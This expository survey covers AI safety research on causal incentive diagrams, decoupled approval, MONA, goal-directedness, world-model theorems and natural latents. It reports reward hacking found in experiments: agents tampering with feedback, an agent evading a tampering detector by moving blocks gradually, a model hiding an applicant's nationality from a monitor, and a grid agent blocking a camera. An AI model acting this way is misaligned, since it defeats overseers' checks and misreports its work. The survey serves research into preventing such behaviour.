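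Everitt and colleagues also analyse a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It sees a model of the user's original opinions and chooses posts. The posts can change those opinions, and the number of clicks depends on both the posts and the changed opinions. The important path is

posts → changed opinions → clicks

Suppose the system can show calm posts or outrage posts. Calm posts leave a moderate user moderate and get 50 clicks. Outrage posts would get only 40 clicks if the user stayed moderate, but they make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 70 of them. A system that maximises clicks will therefore show outrage posts.

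The formal definition holds the posts fixed and replaces the user's opinions with those that a different choice of posts would have produced. Here we keep the outrage posts but give the user the opinions that calm posts would have produced. Clicks fall from 70 to 40, so the system gains 30 clicks by changing the user's opinions, and this causal path creates its incentive to manipulate them.

Breaking either arrow would remove the incentive to change the user's opinions. The designer can't stop posts from affecting people, but can stop changed opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Calm posts then get a reward of 50 and outrage posts get 40, however angry the user would have become. The system still has an incentive to choose posts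 the user likes.

The new diagram is correct only if the click model predicts what the original user would do. If the designer trains it on clicks from users whom earlier posts have angered, it will predict 70 clicks for outrage and the incentive will return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. If moderate users would click on 60 outrage posts, the system would choose outrage posts to get those clicks, and the users would become angry as a side effect.

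### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this repair into a general training method. They call part of an environment delicate, such as a user's political opinions, if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy for an agent to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The designer picks a default action and works out how the delicate part would develop after it. The agent then earns the reward its own action would bring if the delicate part had developed that way. In the recommender example, with calm posts as the default, outrage posts earn 40.

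This method clearly came from the diagrams. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt start from the path criterion, delete the arrows that lead from the agent's action to the delicate part, and derive the objective from the remaining graph. Taylor had already proposed the basic idea in 2016, suggesting that an agent might ignore effects through a chosen channel, and Farquhar and colleagues used the diagrams to extend it to many time steps.

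Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's first test was a small game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, while the path-specific agent takes the long one. If a random action happens to knock the person into the river, the path-specific agent then uses the short path, because it ignores only its own influence on the person. A simple penalty for pushing would also have worked here, as they acknowledge.

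The second test used an existing simulation in which users grow more interested in whatever articles they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. It also worked better than the simulation's original method of moving the recommenders between groups of users, which reduced drift at first but increased it later.

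Preferences still drifted, however, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unmotivated influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Proving stability is hard. Experiments alone also can't identify the necessary path-specific effects over several time steps, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

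### Decoupled approval

An agent can also earn reward by interfering with the feedback itself. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent can be myopic and choose the action with the highest expected approval.

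Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers with the rating system half the time. The supervisor's true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. Under ordinary approval training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

Under decoupled approval, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Tampering still adds 10 points half the time, but because the draws are independent, it raises the score of either action by 5 on average. Working now scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

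This works if tampering raises all ratings equally. It can fail if an action raises its own rating in particular, for example by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Agents were trained to collect apples in a simulated 3D world, where the distance between two movable blocks represented their feedback. An agent could corrupt its feedback by pushing a block.

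| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

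Most of the improvement over standard training came from myopic approval, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The fairest comparison for decoupling is therefore with ordinary approval, and decoupling did better with both learning algorithms, though each result averages only two runs. The comparison with standard training is less fair because the simulated supervisor's foresight came from an agent trained on incorruptible reward, whereas a real developer would need people who could judge actions that well.

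The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Researchers seem to have used the diagrams to describe this method rather than to derive it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had appeared the year before, and Everitt worked on both the diagrams and decoupled approval. But Uesato and colleagues trace their method to Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents and to earlier work on decoupling. They cite the diagrams as related work and prove their results directly from the learning algorithm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reinterpreted the method as a special case of path-specific objectives.

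### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied myopic training to language models in *MONA*. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), targets reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward also reinforces the early action. Under MONA, each action earns only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action leads to.

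Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments and gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards in each.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | Earned less measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests |
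| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text | Scored about as well as possible without using nationality |
| An agent on a grid must push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

The comparison is well matched because only the training horizon differed. In the programming task, multi-step hacks appeared during training under both methods, so MONA did not succeed merely because the model never found them.

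In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned to pass on hidden information, but not that pressure from the monitor caused the hiding.

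MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In another version of the loan task, approval came from letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task and checking the result. The hidden signals returned, because the agent could now earn approval by influencing the frozen model. In the causal diagram, this restores a path from the action, through its consequences, to the reward.

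MONA has substantial drawbacks. An agent trained this way will not learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. MONA also does nothing about hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs or flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, and suggest trying better monitoring first. Some existing training already resembles MONA, since developers often reward a chatbot for people's ratings of single replies, a practice they adopted without any help from the diagrams.

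MONA is more closely linked to the diagrams than decoupled approval is, but the paper still presents them as a way to formalise an idea it has already explained. It proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate results of its action and the reward and approval for that action, but not any later states or rewards. The proof is straightforward once the diagram is drawn. Farquhar and colleagues describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim to MONA's. They thank Everitt for discussing how to apply the framework, and they say that analysis with diagrams led to decoupled approval, which is more credit than Uesato and colleagues gave the diagrams.

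Heath (2026), an independent researcher, returned to the grid task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original paper, a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases, and one trained with MONA never did. Heath checked these figures against the released data but did not repeat the full training. He then replaced the perfect overseer with simple learned classifiers. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked the reward but did what the designer intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer.

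As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. They don't show whether MONA works with an imperfect learned overseer, which any real use would require.

### Would a network learn the incentive?

The main objection to incentive analysis is that a diagram describes an optimal agent, while a network trained by gradient descent may never discover a strategy that would earn more reward. Uesato and colleagues reply that the incentive still matters because a more capable system might discover that strategy later.

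A more worrying possibility is that a network could learn harmful behaviour for which the diagram shows no incentive. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the encouragement that reinforcement learning gives to multi-step hacking, so a model could still hack because of a character it acquired in other training. They also cite Ngo (2020), who questioned the value of myopic training because a network might learn to pursue longer-term aims of its own.

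A learning algorithm can optimise something other than the reward its designers wrote down. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. Uesato and colleagues found a case where, without this correction, the algorithm learns to tamper even though the feedback is the same. In the apple task, removing the correction raised tampering from 12 to 19 percent. A diagram of only the agent, its environment and its reward would not show this difference.

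Training with several interacting parts causes a similar problem. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict their reward. The actor directly maximises the critic's score, so under the single-agent criterion it has no incentive to control the environment. But the critic's scores follow the real rewards, so the actor behaves as if it had that incentive.

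Defenders can reply that incentive analysis concerns the pressure training applies, and that this pressure predicted behaviour fairly well in the experiments. For example, the agents trained on ordinary approval had an incentive to tamper when it brought immediate reward but no incentive to seek out future opportunities, and they tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples.

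This is a good reason to use diagrams when choosing a training objective. Removing a harmful incentive is worthwhile even if it guarantees nothing, as long as the drawbacks are acceptable. But the reply does not help with a network whose goals came from something other than the training objective. Researchers have to study the network or its behaviour to find those goals.

### Measuring goals and deception

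*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how well a given goal predicts what an agent does. For each level of success the agent could achieve, the method constructs a model agent that pursues the goal and behaves as randomly as possible while still reaching that level. The score depends on how accurately the best-fitting model predicts the real agent's choices.

Suppose the goal favours turning left over turning right, and the agent turns left 90 percent of the time. The best model predicts left with probability 0.9. On average, the log-probability it assigns to the agent's choices is 0.37 higher per choice than a coin flip's. The difference would be 0.69 for an agent that always turned left and zero for one that turned at random.

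This measure allows for imperfect agents, but it can't tell whether the agent turned right because it was only weakly pursuing the goal or because it sometimes confused left and right. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate willingness from ability by measuring how fully a model uses the capabilities it has. Suppose a model can look up prices and compare numbers when asked to do either, but skips some of the lookups when asked to find the cheapest supplier. Its low score would then reflect less than full pursuit of the goal. Raw task performance can't distinguish this from a lack of ability, so the right baseline is what the model's separate abilities would allow. Across four main tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

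A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combined behavioural tests with probes of a language model agent's activations. The agent handled changes to the environment that kept the task equally difficult, and tasks that required intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A single score for goal-directedness would not show this weakness, nor would a diagram drawn from the assigned goal.

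Ward and colleagues (2023) used causal models of games to define intention and deception. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the definition of intention with a defender who is usually strong but occasionally weak. An attacker sees only whether the defender defends or retreats, and attacks if the defender retreats. The defender's best policy is always to defend, even when weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. By this definition, the defender intends to prevent an attack when it bluffs.

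These definitions refer only to behaviour, so a tester could apply them without knowing how the agent works. But the tester has to know what the agent would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed. That is easy to calculate in a game with two moves per player, but much harder for a language model in a long conversation, where the tester must also decide which outcomes and alternative policies to consider.

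## Causal theory: proofs that capable agents contain world models

To draw an incentive diagram, a researcher has to know how the parts of an environment affect one another. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned this too. In principle, we can recover what it has learned by watching how its choices change as the environment changes.

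The idea that capable agents contain world models is much older than the proof. Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. As Wentworth explained in 2021, it implies only that an optimal controller can choose its action as a fixed function of the system's state. A function that gives the same action in every state would qualify, so the theorem does not show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although people often cite it for that claim.

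### The 2024 theorem and its conditions

A causal model is a graph showing which variables directly affect which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can be used to predict what will happen if someone intervenes, unlike a list of correlations. An agent's regret is how much less expected utility it gets than it would with the best possible policy.

Richens and Everitt consider changes such as fixing a variable at some value, adding noise to it, or choosing randomly between several such changes. If an agent has zero regret under all of them, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. The approximate model may omit weak causal links, but every link it includes is real. Conversely, an agent with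 an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any of these changes.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. It learns which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to detect the change itself needs at least as much knowledge.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
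- The best decision must depend on the environment. If one decision is always best, the agent doesn't need to know anything.
- The environment must not be finely balanced, for example so that a variable changes the spread of the agent's utility but never its average.

Whoever extracts the model also has to know the agent's utility function and the list of variables.

### Finding where the choice flips

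Suppose an agent decides whether to take an umbrella. Compared with leaving it at home, taking it gains 4 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. The agent chooses optimally, and we want to find p, the probability of rain.

1. We ask what the agent would do in ordinary weather, and it takes the umbrella. This tells us only that p is at least 0.2.
2. We ask what it would do if something forced the weather to be dry, and it leaves the umbrella.
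3. We ask about mixtures, where the weather is ordinary with probability q and otherwise forced to be dry. The umbrella's average gain is then 5pq − 1, so the agent should switch at q = 1/(5p).
4. We try different values of q and find that the choice flips at 0.4, so p = 0.5.

An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could flip anywhere between 0.36 and 0.44, which would give an estimate of p between about 0.45 and 0.56.

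To find causes, we repeat the procedure while fixing another variable. Suppose the choice flips at 0.25 when we force a west wind and at 0.5 when we force an east wind. The probability of rain is then 0.8 with a west wind and 0.4 with an east wind, so the wind affects the rain. Since it rains half the time overall, the wind must blow from the west a quarter of the time. We have learned about the wind even though the agent's utility depends only on the rain. The general proof also works backwards, from the utility to its causes and then to their causes.

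Richens and Everitt tested this procedure in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. When they allowed regret of up to 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal direction about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They calculated the best decision instead of training agents, and whenever the other decision was within the allowed regret, they picked one of the two at random. The experiment therefore tests the extraction procedure, but not whether training produces agents that meet the theorem's conditions.

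Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the condition that the agent's decision must not affect its environment. Most agents do affect their environment, as a factory robot does when it moves around and uses tools. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent can be used to work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. Their extraction algorithm still relies on an optimal policy oracle, an idealised agent that returns the best policy for every distribution shift.

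### Varying the goal instead of the environment

Few people could test an agent under every possible change to its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the environment fixed and changes the agent's goal. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The world model is the set of transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

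Suppose pushing a stuck door opens it with probability 0.3. We ask a robot to press either a green or a red button and then push the closed door on ten occasions. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

With k = 2, green would succeed with probability 0.38 and red with probability 0.62, so a capable robot presses red. With k = 3, green would succeed with probability 0.65, so it presses green. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. Only the first action matters, so the robot never has to push the door.

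Let δ be the agent's failure rate, defined so that its chance of achieving any goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with goals of depth 101 (50 pushes) and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. With δ = 0.5 it is at most 0.092, so even an agent that fails much more often than an optimal agent would must know a lot about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

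The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. If the door opened only once in 1,000 pushes, the bound with δ = 0.1 would be 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the door ever opens. This is a drawback for safety, where rare outcomes often matter most.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model in this sense. They need to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't derive a useful bound on any transition probability from such an agent's choices.

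The 2025 theorem also guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. An agent that can predict when they come on can plan for any goal without knowing whether the light triggers the siren. It would need to know this only if someone disconnected the light.

### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues ran their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, collected by acting at random, and trained ten agents with each amount. The table shows the average error in the transition probabilities they extracted.

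| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average, so it may also work on other imperfect agents.

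However, these agents had an explicit world model from the start. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience, then used them to plan and to compare the two options in either-or questions. The experiment was a fair test of the extraction algorithm, which used only the agent's choices, but it provides no evidence that a network without a built-in model would develop one.

The extraction method also gave no advantage over counting outcomes in the agents' training data. If the steps were spread evenly over the 100 combinations of state and action, and a typical outcome had a probability of 0.2, counting would give average errors of roughly 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03. These roughly match the errors in the bottom row, which suggests that the method recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. It would be more useful to someone who had access to an agent but not to its data.

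The number of questions depends on the size of the environment. This one has 2,000 possible transitions, so trying up to 50 thresholds for each would take up to 100,000 questions. A binary search would need about six per transition, or 12,000 in all. An environment with 1,000 states and five actions would have 5 million transitions, and a binary search would take about 30 million questions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't see the whole state. For random agents, δ must be below one half and the guarantee is weaker. In the door example with 50 pushes and δ = 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.068 to 0.113. The questioner would also have to repeat each question to find out which action the agent chooses more often.

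Cifuentes also showed that simpler questions are enough. "At most 3 of 10" covers 176 sequences of successes and failures, while each of his questions involves only two. This extends the result to less capable agents, because they don't have to handle such complicated goals.

### Where the model is and whether anyone can read it

None of these theorems locates the world model inside a network. Suppose someone stored the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table. We could extract a world model from the table, but no part of it would simulate the world or plan. Richens and colleagues likewise caution that they proved a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A network computes its policy from its activations, so the information must be somewhere in the network, but it could be spread out in a form that is very hard to read.

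The guarantee also assumes that the agent pursues the goals we give it. A deceptive agent could deliberately choose the wrong button, and we would extract a false model. This would not contradict the theorem, because the agent's failure rate on those goals would be high. But we might not notice the failures, because δ compares the agent with the best possible policy, which is hard to calculate without already knowing the environment.

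A developer might care more about what an agent believes than about what is true. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. Recovering the model would be valuable for alignment, but the result assumes that the agent has one and acts on it consistently.

It is unclear whether present language models meet the conditions. The theorems assume a finite list of states, but a conversation or a computer system has far too many states to go through one by one. They also assume reliable performance across a family of long goals, which may be too much to expect of agents as easily distracted as the one in the earlier study of goal-directedness. The small experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough, but someone would have to check this for language models.

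### Probing found world models first

Researchers had found evidence of world models inside networks before either theorem appeared. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained probes to read the board state from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training data. Richens and Everitt cite this as a sign that the network had learned something much like a causal model. The result supports the general idea behind their theorem, but it doesn't count as a prediction of the theorem because it came first.

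| | Probing | Extraction from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations | Answers to questions about goals or changes |
| What it recovers | Usually the current state, such as where the pieces are | How actions change the state, or what causes what |
| Works on an agent that plans badly | Possibly | No guarantee |
| Shows where the information is | Yes, at least roughly | No |

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can be unclear whether the network represents the board or the probe computes it from other information. Extraction avoids this problem, and changing the activations, as Li's team did, helps to resolve it for probing. Probing is clearly more practical today for a developer who has the weights and wants to monitor what a network represents. Extraction could help if the weights are private, or if the developer wants to know what an agent predicts its actions will do.

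Recent work on language models has mostly tried to train world models rather than extract them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train a language model to simulate agents' environments. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict the next state of text environments could track the state over long interactions, although their reliability depended on how well the training data covered the agent's behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that even ordinary text can teach a model about the world, because it contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences.

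*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) examines whether language models can accurately track a changing environment without an explicit simulator. It compares language models that choose actions directly with an agent trained in such a simulator. According to the paper, the experiment's results should not be generalized.

Researchers could test the theorems directly in a text game with known rules by asking a language model agent the either-or questions and comparing the extracted probabilities with the true ones. The obvious baseline would be to ask the model how likely each outcome is, which takes one question per transition. Extraction would be worth the extra questions if the agent's choices revealed knowledge that its direct answers left out or misrepresented.

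## Natural latents: a theory of shared concepts with few direct tests

Even if every capable agent contains a world model, two agents could build theirs from different internal variables. Suppose Alice and Bob predict the same series of coin flips equally well. Alice's model contains a number for the coin's bias, while Bob's is a neural network with thousands of activations, none of them labelled "bias". Wentworth and Lorell ask which of Alice's variables she could be sure of finding in any model Bob might use.

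### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Suppose we divide what both agents observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, a machine prints two tickets of the same colour, either red or blue, each with its own random serial number. The colour is a natural latent because either ticket shows it and the tickets have nothing else in common. The colour together with the first ticket's serial number also mediates, but this combination fails redundancy because the second ticket gives no information about that serial number.

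Real cases meet the two conditions only approximately, and we can measure both errors in bits. The mediation error is how much we can still learn about X₂ from X₁ once we know Λ. The redundancy error is how much uncertainty about Λ remains after we see only one of the parts. If the machine printed the second ticket in the wrong colour 1 percent of the time, seeing that ticket would leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the colour of the first.

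Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, chunks far enough apart are nearly independent. But often there is no natural latent. For example, the rainfall in two towns may be loosely related, but neither town's rainfall determines whatever they have in common.

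### The translation theorem

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part holds because anything that both X₁ and X₂ reveal is information they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. If his mediation error is ε_med and neither of her redundancy errors exceeds ε_red, the uncertainty about her latent that remains once we know his is at most

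ε_med + 2ε_red

For the "only if" part, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about X₂ from it. He could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition. In the ticket example, Bob might remember only the second ticket, which gives him the colour but not the first ticket's serial number.

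Wentworth and Lorell claim that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions can guarantee translation. The claim is correct, but it depends on Bob being free to choose any latent that mediates. If we knew that Bob was a transformer trained on the same text as Alice, a weaker condition might be enough. The guarantee also covers only latents that account for everything the two parts share, so a researcher who picks out one group of activations in Bob's network can't be sure it contains Alice's latent.

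### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Either half of the flips lets us estimate the bias, typically to within about 0.02, and the two halves are independent given the bias. The bias therefore seems to be approximately a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell use a similar intuitive example, the bias of a die with 500 rolls in each half.

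The errors in bits are less encouraging. The two halves share about 3.4 bits of information, and the table shows approximate errors for three possible latents.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 | Infinite |
| Bias rounded to the nearest tenth | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Whether the coin favours heads | 2.5 | 0.06 |

The exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, which no finite number of flips can determine. Rounding makes the redundancy error finite, but the halves still share some information about where the bias lies within the rounded range. More flips reduce the redundancy error but increase the mediation error, because the halves then share finer detail about the bias. Finer rounding has the opposite effect. With enough flips, both errors can be small compared with the total shared information, but no choice of rounding brings both close to zero.

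An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, used a looser definition. In it, Wentworth and Lorell measured how much one part adds to our knowledge of the latent once we know the rest. For the exact bias, the second half of the flips adds only about half a bit. The guarantee was also weaker, because it ensured that Bob's latent contained all the information Alice's latent had about the observations, but not that it determined her latent exactly.

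The paper's own calculation compares the majority outcome, heads or tails, in two batches of 1,000 flips. Knowing the majority in one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias can work out the first batch's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the bound is reasonably tight here. But this example illustrates only the theorem's "if" part. The majority isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches share.

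### What a test on a trained network would measure

Wentworth expects researchers to find a candidate signal inside a network by any method, then check whether it meets the two conditions for some choice of X₁ and X₂. For example, the network could be a language model reading news articles, the candidate a set of activations that seems to represent the topic, and X₁ and X₂ the two halves of each article.

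1. To measure redundancy, we train one model to predict the candidate's value from the first half of the article and another to predict it from the second half. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains.
2. To measure mediation, we give a model the candidate's value and see how well it predicts the second half. We then give it the first half as well. The mediation error is the number of bits by which its prediction improves.
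3. We compare both errors with the total information that the halves share.

The topic would probably fail. Suppose the second half takes 2,000 bits to encode on its own, 1,700 if we know the first half, and 1,960 if we know only the topic. The halves share 300 bits, and the topic accounts for 40 of them. Most of the other 260 would come from names, places and the writer's style. Wentworth and Lorell expect everyday concepts such as trees and cars to need several latents, each natural only when others are known. A test of the basic conditions could therefore miss many of the concepts people care about.

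The measurements also depend on how good the predictors are. A weak predictor may miss information in the first half about the second, which makes mediation look better than it is. It also leaves too much uncertainty about the candidate, which makes redundancy look worse than it is.

The theorem is already proved, so a test like this would check whether networks contain natural latents and whether these correspond to anything useful. The obvious baseline is an ordinary probe trained on examples that people have labelled by topic. To beat it, the theory would have to predict something without new labels, such as which of one network's concepts a researcher will also find in another.

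Hardly anyone has run even simple tests of the theory. In 2022, Wentworth did some checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but they concerned an older definition based on information that survives over long distances. Neither version of the 2025 paper includes an experiment on a neural network. Later numerical work used small invented distributions, mostly to look for counterexamples to proposed theorems. No one appears to have published a measurement of both errors in a trained network, so the program has not yet passed even the measurement test.

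### Networks that learn similar representations

Wentworth and Lorell point to indirect evidence that different minds tend to use the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and can often merge separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

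The full evidence is more mixed than this list. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) notes that different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, and that transformers of many sizes learn induction heads. It also describes studies that found differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks trained on a family of algebra problems learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data.

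Strong convergence still wouldn't show that the shared variables are natural latents. Suppose we train two networks to report whether a string of random bits contains an even number of ones. Both will represent the answer because we gave them the same task, and a researcher could translate it perfectly from one network to the other. But the answer fails the redundancy condition because it can't be inferred from either half of the string alone. It also fails the mediation condition because the two halves are independent at first but become dependent once we know the answer.

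Nor would low similarity refute the theory. Two networks could share every natural latent and differ in everything else they represent.

The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. If two image networks both respond very strongly to brightness, a score based on overall distances between activations could be high even though the networks disagree about what the objects are. Translating all of one network's representations into another's would be a stricter test, but the example with random bits shows that even a perfect translation can exist without mediation or redundancy. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure both conditions for the variables that the networks share.

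### Objections to the natural abstraction program

Natural latents grew out of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has compact high-level summaries and that many different minds learn to use them. Jenner and colleagues reviewed the program in 2023, turned two of its proof sketches into full proofs, and identified several gaps.

Their most important objection for alignment is that information theory ignores how information is encoded. A one-way function's output determines its input, but nobody can feasibly compute the input from the output. Bob's latent could similarly determine Alice's even if translating between them were computationally infeasible. Wentworth fully agreed and said that encoding was his main focus at the time. The 2025 theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't limit how hard it is to compute, so the problem remains unsolved.

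They also objected that the results depend on how one divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, either one reveals the side. But physicists might equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance doesn't reveal the side. Wentworth replied that the world's structure favours variables that describe small local regions, so we shouldn't combine distant regions in one variable. The critics remained tentatively sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable description. Wentworth's reply is more convincing for physical systems than for text, where one could divide an article into halves, alternate sentences or single words and get different natural latents.

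Another objection was that the main theorem at the time applied only at infinite distance, while many useful concepts matter only nearby. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the 2025 theorem improves on the earlier one by giving explicit errors for finite systems. Critics also objected that he had called the claim that distant information has a low-dimensional summary "basically proven", although the proofs didn't address dimension. He conceded that he had been overexcited.

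Jenner and colleagues pointed out that no theorem showed that learning systems acquire natural abstractions. The 2025 paper gives only an informal argument that they do. A system with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that mediates, which is the natural latent if one exists. This is plausible, but it does not cover what gradient descent finds.

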